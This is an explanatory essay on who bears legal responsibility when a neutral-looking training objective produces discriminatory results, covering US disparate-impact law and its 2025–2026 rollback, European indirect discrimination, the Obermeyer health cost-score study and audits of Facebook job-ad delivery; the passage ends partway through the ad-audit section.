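# Who is responsible when a neutral-looking training objective produces skewed behaviour

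## The legal test for rules that are neutral in form and unequal in effect

Engineers train an AI system by choosing a quantity, such as the error in predicting a patient's medical costs or the number of clicks a post attracts, and adjusting the system to make that quantity as low or as high as they can. The quantity rarely refers to race, sex or political opinion, but the finished system may still treat one group of people worse than another, or favour one kind of content over another. Often, anyone who had thought hard about the quantity could have predicted this skew. Responsibility for it could lie with the developer, meaning the organisation that builds or trains the system, or with the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses it to make decisions or serve people. It is also possible that no one is responsible, since no one asked for the result.

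Courts have dealt with a version of this problem since 1971, in cases involving school diplomas and paper tests. Under the US legal theory of disparate impact, a facially neutral practice (one that makes no mention of a protected group) can be unlawful because of its unequal effect, without proof that anyone intended it. Disparate treatment, the more familiar wrong, means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Judges and legislators have spent half a century working out when an unequal effect is excusable, so their test is a useful place to start with AI. However, they built it mostly for employers, and the current US administration is trying to dismantle it.

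### Choosing what a model predicts

A training objective is the quantity that engineers adjust a model to maximise or minimise during training. In a common case the model learns from past records. Each record *i* holds some facts *x*ᵢ about a person and an outcome *y*ᵢ, and training searches for the settings θ that make the average error

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

as small as possible. Here f_θ(*x*ᵢ) is the model's prediction for that person, and ℓ is a penalty for missing, for instance the squared difference between prediction and outcome. The outcome *y* is the target variable: the measurable thing that the model learns to predict, often a stand-in for something its makers care about and cannot measure.

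The formula mentions no group, but skew can still enter through *y*. Suppose an employer wants to hire people who will do a job well and uses supervisors' past ratings as *y*. With a squared penalty and plenty of data, the best possible model predicts the average rating of past workers who share an applicant's facts. If supervisors rated older workers half a point lower for the same work, and age can be inferred from the facts, the model will rate older applicants half a point lower too. Doing so makes it more accurate at predicting ratings. *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* (Cofone, 2025) makes the general point that accuracy is always relative to an output variable that somebody chose.

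*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014), published in the California Law Review in 2016, brought this problem to lawyers' attention. Solon Barocas, who studies the ethics of machine learning, and the legal scholar Andrew Selbst examined what Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute on employment discrimination, could do about hiring by algorithm. They summarised their argument for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015). They told the commissioners that an employer who wants "good" employees must first define "good" as something a computer can count. Reasonable people will disagree about the definition, and each one may weigh more or less heavily on a protected group. Designers can consider a definition's predicted effect when they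 choose it, and Barocas and Selbst argued that they must do so at the outset if they are to avoid the effect at all.

One of their examples is Evolv, a firm that built a tool to predict which workers would soon quit. Distance between home and workplace was among the best predictors. Because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, distance can also be a good predictor of race, so Evolv left it out. Other companies used distance for the same purpose, so whether to include it was a choice made by people at each company.

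Someone chooses the target variable, but not necessarily after careful thought. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) drew on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team. They found that the team kept renegotiating how to define its problem, and that data scientists rarely settle such questions with fairness explicitly in mind. This makes it harder to identify a responsible person, because the choice may have emerged from many meetings about what data the company had. There will usually be no bad motive to support a legal theory that requires one.

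### Griggs v. Duke Power

Before 1965 Duke Power openly confined Black workers at its Dan River plant in North Carolina to the labor department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. From 1955 it also required a high school diploma for the better departments. On the day Title VII took effect, the company added two written aptitude tests. Willie Griggs and twelve other Black employees sued, as Martin recounts in *Griggs v. Duke Power*.

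Both requirements applied to everyone, but they affected Black and white candidates very differently. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, against 12% of Black men. In another case, the EEOC had found that 58% of white candidates passed a set of tests that included the two the company used, against 6% of Black candidates. In a briefing for the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an advocacy coalition, the civil rights lawyer Chiraag Bains stresses that neither requirement had been shown to relate to the work. White employees who had entered the better departments earlier, without a diploma or tests, continued to do their jobs satisfactorily.

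The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the workers in 1971. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Title VII forbids open discrimination and also "practices that are fair in form, but discriminatory in operation." The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, and Burger left that finding in place. He held that a requirement that kept Black workers out and did not measure their ability to do the job was unlawful even if the employer meant well. An employer could keep a requirement that excluded Black workers only by showing that it was a business necessity, which meant that it was related to job performance.

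The state, not Duke Power, created the gap in schooling through decades of segregated and inferior schools for Black children. The company was held liable for turning that gap into a barrier that its jobs did not require. The same can be argued about a developer who trains a model on records of an unequal society, and the dispute over causation described below depends on whether that argument holds.

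### Who must prove what

The procedure that grew out of *Griggs* shifts the burden of proof between claimant and defendant from one point to the next. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), a case about Alaskan salmon canneries, the U.S. Supreme Court made the procedure much easier for employers. They had only to produce some evidence of a business justification, and the workers then had to persuade the court that the justification was bad. Congress reversed that part of the ruling in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 and wrote the procedure into Title VII as section 703(k), which appears in the EEOC's *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* (1964).

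The claimant must first demonstrate that a particular practice of the employer "causes a disparate impact" on people of a given race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In practice, claimants do this with statistics. According to Bains, these should compare the people the employer selected with the people qualified and available for the job, and the difference should be large enough that chance would produce it less than 5% of the time.

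The burden then moves to the employer, who must demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The statute defines "demonstrate" to require persuasion as well as evidence. Congress did not define business necessity further, and courts have differed over how strict the requirement is. Barocas and Selbst doubted that this step would rule out many algorithms. Under the EEOC's guidelines, an employer can justify a selection method by showing that its results correlate with an important element of job performance, and machine learning is a technique for finding correlations. They wrote that Title VII "would appear to bless" the practice unless someone can show that the correlations are spurious.

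The target variable remains open to challenge. A court can ask whether the trait that the model predicts matters to the job before it asks how well the model predicts it. An employer can't defend a model by showing that it accurately predicts supervisors' ratings if those ratings measure how well people get on with their supervisors. Barocas and Selbst concluded that an employer could be liable for specifying the problem carelessly, which makes the choice of training objective central to the business necessity defence.

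If the employer proves necessity, the claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that would serve the same need with a smaller unequal effect, and showing that the employer refuses to adopt it. For a faulty model, the obvious alternative is a repaired one, but Barocas and Selbst saw two obstacles. Biased records provide no reliable benchmark for testing the model, so the fault may go undetected. An employer who bought the software may also be unable to examine its workings. It is hard to prove that such an employer refused to fix a model it had no access to, and the statute has no separate step for the developer, who could have fixed it.

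Proof of disparate impact also entitles a plaintiff to less than proof of intent does. The *Civil Rights Act of 1991* (Teaching American History, 1991) added damages only for victims of intentional discrimination. A court that finds disparate impact can order the employer to change the practice and can award back pay, but it cannot punish the employer, which fits a theory of liability that does not require anyone to be at fault.

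### Measuring the effect

The usual first measure is the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. In *Connecticut v. Teal*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1982, candidates for promotion to supervisor in a Connecticut state agency had to pass a written test. Of the 48 Black candidates, 26 passed (54.2%). Of the 259 white candidates, 206 passed (79.5%). The ratio is 54.2 / 79.5 = 0.68.

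Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and other federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio for the Connecticut test is well below that. But the four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb for deciding which cases to examine more closely, and it is misleading in several predictable ways.

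With few applicants, the four-fifths rule can flag differences that are due to chance. If an employer hires 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women, the ratio is 0.70, but a gap that large would occur by chance about a third of the time. With many applicants, the rule is too lenient. If a screening program passes 50% of 40,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.90, well above the threshold. But the gap is about nine standard errors, too large to be chance, and 500 more women would have passed at the men's rate. Software works at this scale, so the rule's leniency matters more for AI than its false positives. The guidelines allow for both problems. Smaller differences can count if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not count if the numbers are small.

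The ratio also depends on which outcome one counts. If 98% of one group and 90% of another pass a fraud check, the ratio of passing rates is 0.92, but the second group fails five times as often. A ratio calculated from applicants also excludes people who never applied, perhaps because an algorithm never showed them the advertisement.

Connecticut also argued that its final promotions favoured Black candidates as a group. After the test, it promoted 11 of the 48 Black candidates (22.9%) and 35 of the 259 white ones (13.5%). Justice Brennan, writing for the Court, held that this "bottom line" did not excuse the test, because promoting others did not help the people the test had excluded. By the same reasoning, an employer could not defend a skewed screening program by balancing the numbers at the interview stage.

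### Naming the practice and proving the cause

Section 703(k) requires the claimant to show that "each particular challenged employment practice" causes a disparate impact. Showing that the workforce is unbalanced is not enough. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor had already acknowledged in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) that claimants may struggle to identify the specific practice when the criteria are subjective. In that case, white supervisors had used their own judgment to pass over a Black bank employee for promotion, and O'Connor accepted that an employer's discretion could have a disparate impact.

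A trained model poses the same problem in another form. It may combine thousands of facts about an applicant, each with little effect by itself, and even the engineers may be unable to say which of them produced the gap. Congress wrote an exception that seems to fit this case, long before such systems existed. If the claimant can show that the elements of a decision-making process "are not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the process as one practice. A single model's score seems a good candidate for this exception. The wider hiring process seems a weaker one, because an employer usually chooses the cut-off, may add screening questions and may have a recruiter review the results. Each of those steps can be studied separately, and a claimant who challenges them all together risks losing at the start. To separate them, the claimant needs records that the employer and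 the developer hold.

The Supreme Court required a stronger causal link between a practice and its effect in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A Dallas nonprofit complained that the Texas agency had approved too many tax credits for low-income housing in Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. The justices held, by five votes to four, that the Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers disparate impact. *The legal doctrine that will be key to preventing AI discrimination*, an earlier Brookings essay by Bains, calls that margin precarious because the Court's membership has since changed. Justice Anthony Kennedy added that courts must apply a "robust causality requirement", so that defendants do not answer for racial disparities they did not create. A claim should fail, for example, if federal law left the agency too little discretion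 to have caused the pattern. When the case went back to the trial judge, the nonprofit lost because it had blamed the agency's use of discretion in general without isolating a specific policy.

How much this requires is unsettled, and the answer matters a great deal for AI. Suppose a model turns down more Black tenants because it weighs past evictions, and Black tenants in the city have more of them. On a strict reading, the landlord and the developer did not cause the disparity, because it was already in the eviction records. On a looser reading, the relevant disparity is in who gets the flat, and the model plainly caused that. The federal appeals court for Virginia took the looser view in *de Reyes v. Waples Mobile Home Park* (2018), which concerned a park that required its tenants to prove legal residence in the United States. Latino families were far more likely to include someone who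 could not. The majority held that the policy caused the disparity in who had to leave, while a dissenting judge attributed it to the make-up of Virginia's undocumented population.

The looser reading fits *Griggs* better, because the company lost that case even though the unequal schooling came before its rule. Neutral rules have unequal effects mostly because people's circumstances are already unequal, so the theory would cover almost no cases if defendants could escape liability by pointing to an earlier inequality. Kennedy was concerned instead that defendants would adopt quotas to avoid liability for their numbers. A court can address that concern by requiring the claimant to name the policy and show that it causes the exclusion.

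### Indirect discrimination in Europe and Britain

European and British law treat similar cases as indirect discrimination. The European Union's Race Equality Directive of 2000 defines this as an apparently neutral "provision, criterion or practice" that would put people of a racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim justifies it and the means are appropriate and necessary. Section 19 of Britain's Equality Act 2010 has a parallel rule, under which the defendant must show that the practice is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim".

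Proportionality takes the place of business necessity. A court weighs what the practice achieves against the harm it does, and in doing so considers whether a less harmful measure would have worked. The defendant therefore has to address alternatives as part of its own defence, whereas under Title VII the claimant must find the alternative and prove that the employer refused it. The difference would matter a good deal in a case about a model, because the people who built the model are the ones who could say whether a better version was available.

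In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered whether claimants alleging indirect discrimination must explain why a rule disadvantages their group. Home Office civil servants had to pass a Core Skills Assessment to be promoted to certain grades. Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at 40.3% of the rate of white candidates, and candidates aged 35 or over at 37.4% of the rate of younger ones. The probability that chance explained either gap was about one in a thousand, but no one could say why the gaps existed. The Court of Appeal had held that the claimants must show the reason. Lady Hale, for a unanimous Supreme Court, disagreed, noting that no definition of indirect discrimination had ever required such an explanation. Claimants need to show only a causal link between the rule and the disadvantage, and they can use statistics to establish it.

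Her reasoning limits liability in two other ways. The employer may show that a particular candidate did not suffer the group's disadvantage because he failed for another reason, such as not preparing or going to the wrong place. The employer can also justify the test. Lady Hale saw no disgrace in having to do so, and observed that a sensible employer will monitor how its practices affect different groups and look for changes that would remove any unequal effect.

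*Essop* concerned an exam, but its facts resemble those of a case about an opaque model, with a large, stable gap between groups and no explanation of how it arises. A claimant in Britain could bring a case about such a model on its outputs alone. An American claimant could perhaps do the same by treating the model as one inseparable practice, but would then face an argument about robust causality that *Essop* largely rules out in Britain.

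### The theory in US law in late 2026

Several federal statutes besides Title VII recognize disparate impact. Bains's Brookings essay lists the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, the Fair Housing Act, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the Voting Rights Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act, along with Title IX, which covers sex discrimination in education, and Title VI, which covers recipients of federal money such as hospitals and police departments. The rules differ by statute. For instance, since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, only the federal government can bring disparate impact claims under Title VI. But no federal statute applies the theory to the sale of goods and services in general, and none of those listed protects political viewpoints.

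On April 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". He told agencies to give its enforcement low priority, told the Attorney General to begin repealing the Title VI regulations that impose it, and ordered a review of pending cases and existing court orders that rely on it. The Justice Department repealed its own Title VI disparate impact rules that December without taking public comment, Bains reports. The Transportation Department rescinded part of its civil rights regulations in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department rescinded its disparate impact rule for schools in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).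 By August, the Federal Trade Commission had also pared back disparate impact (Appel, *FTC pares back disparate impact*, 2026). The federal rules on credit also changed in 2026, as the section on credit and tenant scores explains.

The most important document on employment is a June 9, 2026 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. The chair of the EEOC had requested it, according to Felhaber's *U.S. Department of Justice "Declares" EEOC's Disparate-Impact Framework Unconstitutional*. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they impose liability for effects alone and so press employers to take race into account. It limits disparate-impact liability to practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination".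 Under the opinion, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks are presumed job-related until someone proves otherwise. The opinion would also bring a robust causality requirement into Title VII, according to Knappenberger's *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Courthouse News, 2026). If courts adopted all this, an employer could defend almost any model that predicts something useful.

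Morenoff (2026) goes further, arguing in *Title VII's Classification Bar* that *Griggs* was wrong from the start. Morenoff says the Senate passed the 1964 Act only after Senator Everett Dirksen had inserted the word "intentionally" to rule out liability for effects, and that the 1991 Act did not change the clause that sets out what employers may not do. This history is a serious argument against the reasoning of *Griggs* but a weaker one against the current statute. In 1991 Congress set out in section 703(k) how a claimant establishes "an unlawful employment practice based on disparate impact", which it would have had little reason to do if that liability did not exist. The constitutional objection is harder to dismiss, because Congress cannot cure a constitutional defect by statute, and only the Supreme Court can settle it.

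The EEOC has continued to retreat from disparate impact. By October 2026 it had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*), which appear from that description to be the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. On October 8, the agency rescinded its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

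Zheliabovskii (2026), in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, points out that the June opinion neither changes Title VII nor ends private suits, and the Office of Legal Counsel has no authority over judges. A worker must file a charge with the EEOC before suing, but can go to court alone once the agency has closed it. Claimants have lost an enforcement agency with investigators and the power to demand an employer's records, which is a serious loss when the evidence is in a company's software. State governments can fill part of the gap. Many have their own discrimination statutes that cover unequal effects, and the president does not control their attorneys general or civil rights agencies. Some states have also passed laws specific to AI, which the federal government is contesting separately.

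## A health-risk score trained to predict cost

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programs, which give patients with complicated illnesses help from dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to select the patients likely to benefit most. In October 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues reported in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that one of the most widely used of these products gave Black patients the same scores as white patients who were considerably healthier. The manufacturer had left race out of the inputs. The skew came from the target variable, because the model predicted what a patient would cost and health systems treated that prediction as a measure of how much care the patient needed.

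The findings come from the records of patients treated between 2013 and 2015, and they do not describe the scores on sale in 2026. The case is still unusually clear because the researchers had the model's inputs, target and scores, as well as the patients' later health records. People who study commercial software from outside usually have to guess at several of these.

### How the score worked

The model used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The large academic hospital in the study automatically identified patients for its program if they scored at or above the 97th percentile. For patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, it sent information to their primary care doctors and asked them to consider enrolment.

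Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, all insured, over about 100,000 patient-years. They compared how ill Black and white patients with the same score turned out to be. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. The researchers estimated that the gap in diabetes severity alone implies a 30% difference in mortality.

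They then simulated a program without this gap by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is the study's best-known result, but it does not forecast what a better score would do. The simulation relied on patients' actual illnesses, which no model can know in advance. It also replaced white patients only with Black patients, never with sicker white patients who had also missed the cut-off. When the researchers trained their own models on other targets, the highest Black share they reached at the same cut-off was 26.7%.

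### Why an accurate prediction of cost underestimates need

Spending on a patient can be written as C = *a* × N, where N is how much care the patient needs and *a* is how much the health system spends per unit of need. Ranking patients by C can give a different order from ranking them by N if *a* varies between patients. Suppose *a* is 1 for white patients and 0.8 for Black patients, who find it harder to get care. A white patient with 10 units of need then costs 10, the same as a Black patient with 12.5 units. A model that predicts C perfectly will give these two patients the same score, although the Black patient needs 25% more care. More data would not fix this, because the model already predicts cost perfectly.

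The model can do this without any record of race. If a patient could not get to appointments last year, the claims show few procedures and low costs, and those are good predictors of low costs next year.

The hospital's data fit this account. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, so the score predicted spending about equally well for both. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. They had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Kusner and Loftus (2020) describe the mechanism in *The long road to fairer algorithms*: "treatment that is inaccessible is, by definition, cheaper".

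The study did not establish why the spending gap existed. Obermeyer and colleagues drew on earlier research for likely reasons, none of which the manufacturer caused, including poverty, transport problems, jobs that leave no time for appointments, distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. In one randomised trial, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black.

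Adding race to the inputs would have changed little, since the score already predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Adding race can help when an input is flawed. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) describes a disease-risk score that, without race, underestimated Black patients' risk because their family histories were less complete. Adding race helped correct for this, raising the Black share of the top half of predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. The cost score was trained on the wrong target, so better inputs would only have helped it predict cost more accurately.

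### Unequal effect, necessity and alternatives

The burden-shifting test from employment law applies to a hospital's risk score only by analogy. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those automatically identified, which means the score identified roughly 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients. The four-fifths rule, the usual first measure, would therefore flag a disadvantage to white patients, although the harm was to Black patients. That harm appears only when one compares equally sick patients, much as a court in an employment case should compare qualified candidates. Someone has to decide what counts as qualified before measuring disparity. An auditor who accepted future cost as the qualification would have found almost none.

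The manufacturer could also have argued that it did not cause the disparity, because unequal access to care came first. Duke Power lost a similar argument about unequal schooling. The hospital was using low past spending as a reason to give patients less help in the future, and the manufacturer had supplied the score that it used to do this.

Whether predicting cost was necessary depends on what the program was for. The score's stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs. Cost was a convenient stand-in because insurers already record it for every patient, and predicting it was standard in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries, a professional body, evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. But neither convenience nor custom made cost necessary. A better defence is that these programs exist partly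 to save money, and patients with high future costs offer the largest potential savings. Obermeyer and colleagues accepted that this was reasonable, but pointed out that the programs work mainly by preventing emergencies, and that they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A costly planned operation raises a patient's predicted total, but it isn't an emergency the program could prevent.

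The researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. The table covers the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile. It shows their share of each outcome and how many of them were Black.

| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
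| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The total-cost model has a real advantage in finding the most expensive patients. The avoidable-cost model is better for preventing emergencies, and the share of Black patients in its top group is one and a half times that in the total-cost model's. Even the model trained on chronic conditions finds avoidable costs almost as well as the total-cost model does, with nearly double the share of Black patients. Total cost was therefore hard to justify as a target unless the program wanted expensive patients regardless of why they were expensive. None of the three targets measures how much a patient would gain from the program, which is what a health system would most like to know. Health systems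 assume that the sickest patients gain most, but the study did not test that assumption.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Together, they then changed the training target to an index combining predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the same patients, inputs and training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

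This was a less discriminatory alternative in the ordinary sense. Under Title VII, however, a claimant must also show that the defendant refuses to adopt it, and this manufacturer cooperated once someone had shown it the problem. The refusal requirement therefore leaves little help for patients the score had already passed over, who would have had to win on the question of business necessity instead.

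### What the manufacturer, the hospitals and the insurers controlled

The manufacturer chose the target and the inputs. It also held data that could reveal the skew, as its replication later showed, so it could have checked before anyone outside the company did. It could also correct the fault for all its customers at once.

A hospital could not retrain the product, but it chose to allocate places by predicted cost and had the medical records to test the score. The researchers found the skew in one hospital's data before they had any contact with the manufacturer. A large academic hospital could have done the same, though a small one might not have had the staff.

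The hospital's doctors could override the score for patients below the automatic cut-off, but they corrected little of the skew. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the difference, according to the researchers' test. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each score band would have given 26.9%. A human reviewer is a weak safeguard when the score determines which patients the reviewer considers and the reviewer has no warning of the fault.

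Insurers supplied the spending records and used such scores themselves. One insurer, quoted in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (2023), reported using algorithms in "almost every aspect of our business", including care management. Insurers also shaped the incentives through risk-based contracts, which typically make a health system bear some of the cost of its patients' care and so give it a reason to look for expensive patients. Every patient in the 2019 study came under such a contract. Eight of the largest US health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment on the findings, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

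### How regulators responded

The researchers did not name the product, but two New York officials soon did. On October 25, 2019, Linda Lacewell, the state's superintendent of financial services, and Howard Zucker, its health commissioner, wrote to the chief executive of UnitedHealth Group about Impact Pro, a product of its subsidiary Optum. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it, as Government Technology reported. They called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. They cited New York's ban on insurers relying on, producing or advancing a discriminatory algorithm, as Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* explains. The ban applied to Optum because it belonged to an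 insurance group, and might not have applied to an independent software company.

In a July 2024 memo, Lacewell's former department told insurers that they would be responsible for biased results from outside tools and must look for a less biased alternative if a tool affects one group disproportionately. But the memo, described in Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*, covers underwriting and pricing, not choosing patients for extra care.

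In 2024, the federal government issued a rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. Section 92.210 of the rule prohibits discrimination through any "patient care decision support tool", and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) counts risk assessment tools among them, according to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*. Since May 2025, the section has also required hospitals and insurers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

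That duty is a poor fit for the cost score, because it depends on a tool's inputs and the score's fault was in its target. The duty would cover the score only because the inputs happened to include age and sex. A version trained only on diagnoses and bills could have the same racial skew and fall outside the duty, though the general prohibition would still apply. The rule also places the work on the buyer. Under the definitions in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), it binds recipients of federal funds, HHS itself and the insurance marketplaces. It does not cover a company that only sells software to hospitals, even though only that company can change the target.

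A federal court in Mississippi struck down provisions on gender identity in the rule in October 2025, but the notice that HHS published in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the rest, including Section 92.210, remains in force. How vigorously HHS will enforce the section is uncertain. In 2025 the American College of Radiology pointed to changed policy priorities, a reorganisation of the department and the removal of compliance resources from the web.

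On July 23, 2026, HHS ended disparate impact liability under its Title VI rules, with immediate effect. It will now treat statistical disparities only as evidence of intent. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) notes that the change is limited to Title VI. However, section 1557 defines the racial discrimination it forbids by reference to Title VI, so a hospital could now argue that section 1557 doesn't cover an unintended skew against Black patients either. Courts would have to decide whether that argument is correct.

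Paula Stannard, who directs the department's civil rights office, defended the change by saying that HHS would not press hospitals "to sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". That is a fair objection to quotas, but the index that removed 84% of the excess set no quota for Black patients and used no information about race. The researchers and the manufacturer needed race only to measure the skew, and a hospital has less reason to measure it if no one can hold it liable for the result.

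There is little evidence on whether such scores have since improved. In 2019 the researchers and the manufacturer hoped to use better targets in a future version. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) credits the researchers with a corrected algorithm, but the only source it cites for this is the 2019 article. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) reports that there was still no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking for bias in health models already in use, so each hospital has to devise its own.

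## Facebook job advertisements delivered by predicted response

An employer who advertises on Facebook chooses an audience, such as all adults in North Carolina, but can rarely afford to reach everyone in it. Meta, which owns Facebook, decides who in that audience sees the ad, and it favours the people it predicts will respond. Researchers who requested the same broad audience for every ad found that Facebook showed lumber jobs mostly to men and supermarket cashier jobs mostly to women. This skew can arise even if the employer only wants applicants and Meta only wants responses.

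The hospital's cost score ranked existing patients. Ad delivery acts earlier, by affecting who finds out about a job. Someone who never sees a job ad has no rejection to complain about, so most of the evidence comes from researchers who bought ads and recorded who saw them.

### How a small difference in prediction becomes exclusion

Each time Facebook has room to show a user an ad, it runs an auction among the ads whose audience includes that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for an ad's value:

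total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for a response, such as a click or a job application. The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that this user will respond, so the response is the target variable. The quality score rates the ad's text and images. Most advertisers set only a budget and let Meta bid for them. Meta's models then produce all three numbers, and the advertiser sees none of them.

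Suppose an employer bids $10 per response, and Meta predicts that 2.0% of men and 1.6% of women will respond. Leaving out the quality score, the ad is worth $0.20 when the user is a man and $0.16 when the user is a woman. If a rival ad is worth $0.18 for everyone, the job ad wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman. No woman sees the ad, even though the model predicts that women are four-fifths as likely as men to respond.

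Real auctions have many rivals, which makes the result less extreme. If the best rival's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0.10 and $0.30, the job ad wins 50% of its auctions for men and 30% of those for women. The ratio between these rates is 0.60, which is below the four-fifths threshold. The ratio between the predictions was 0.80, which would have passed. An auditor who tested only the model's predictions could miss most of the disparity.

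Prices can also skew who sees an ad, even when the predictions are equal. If other advertisers pay more to reach women, an ad with a low bid will lose more of its auctions for women. In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues tested this by running identical ads with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55% of the audience at very low budgets and less than 45% at high ones. The higher price of reaching women may explain why, in an earlier experiment, ads for careers in science and technology reached more men than women, even though women were more likely to click on them.

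### Audits of job ads

In March 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) charged Facebook with discrimination in housing ads, partly because of how it delivered them. Facebook replied that HUD had "no evidence" that the company's delivery system played a role. The following month, Ali and colleagues published evidence that it did, after spending more than $8,500 on ads.

The researchers advertised eleven kinds of job, using five different images for each, to a single audience of North Carolina voters. All the ads ran at the same time with the same bidding strategy, so they faced the same competition. Facebook reports the sex of the people an ad reaches but not their race, so the researchers chose white voters from one set of media markets and Black voters from another, and inferred race from location. In the most extreme cases, the audience reached was 90% male and 72%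 white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs.

To test whether Facebook was reacting to the first people who saw each ad, the researchers made images of stereotypically masculine or feminine subjects 98% transparent. People saw a white square, but software could still read the picture. When the ads targeted all US adults, those with invisible masculine images reached an audience that was about 60% men, compared with about 45% men for those with invisible feminine images. Viewers could not have reacted to a difference they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have classified the images and predicted who would be interested. It probably learned to make those predictions from the past behaviour of other users, but the researchers could not check this in the experiment.

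These results left Facebook with a possible defence, because employers may lawfully look for qualified people. If more men than women in the audience were qualified for lumber work, some of the skew might reflect qualifications. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, addressed this by advertising pairs of real jobs that required similar qualifications at employers with different proportions of women:

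- The delivery driver jobs were at Domino's, where 98% of drivers were men, and Instacart, where more than half were women.
- The software engineering jobs were at Nvidia, where 19% of all employees were women, and Netflix, where women held 35% of technical jobs.
- The sales jobs were at a car dealership and a jeweller. Nationally, women made up 17.9% of sales staff at car dealerships and 62% at jewellery stores.

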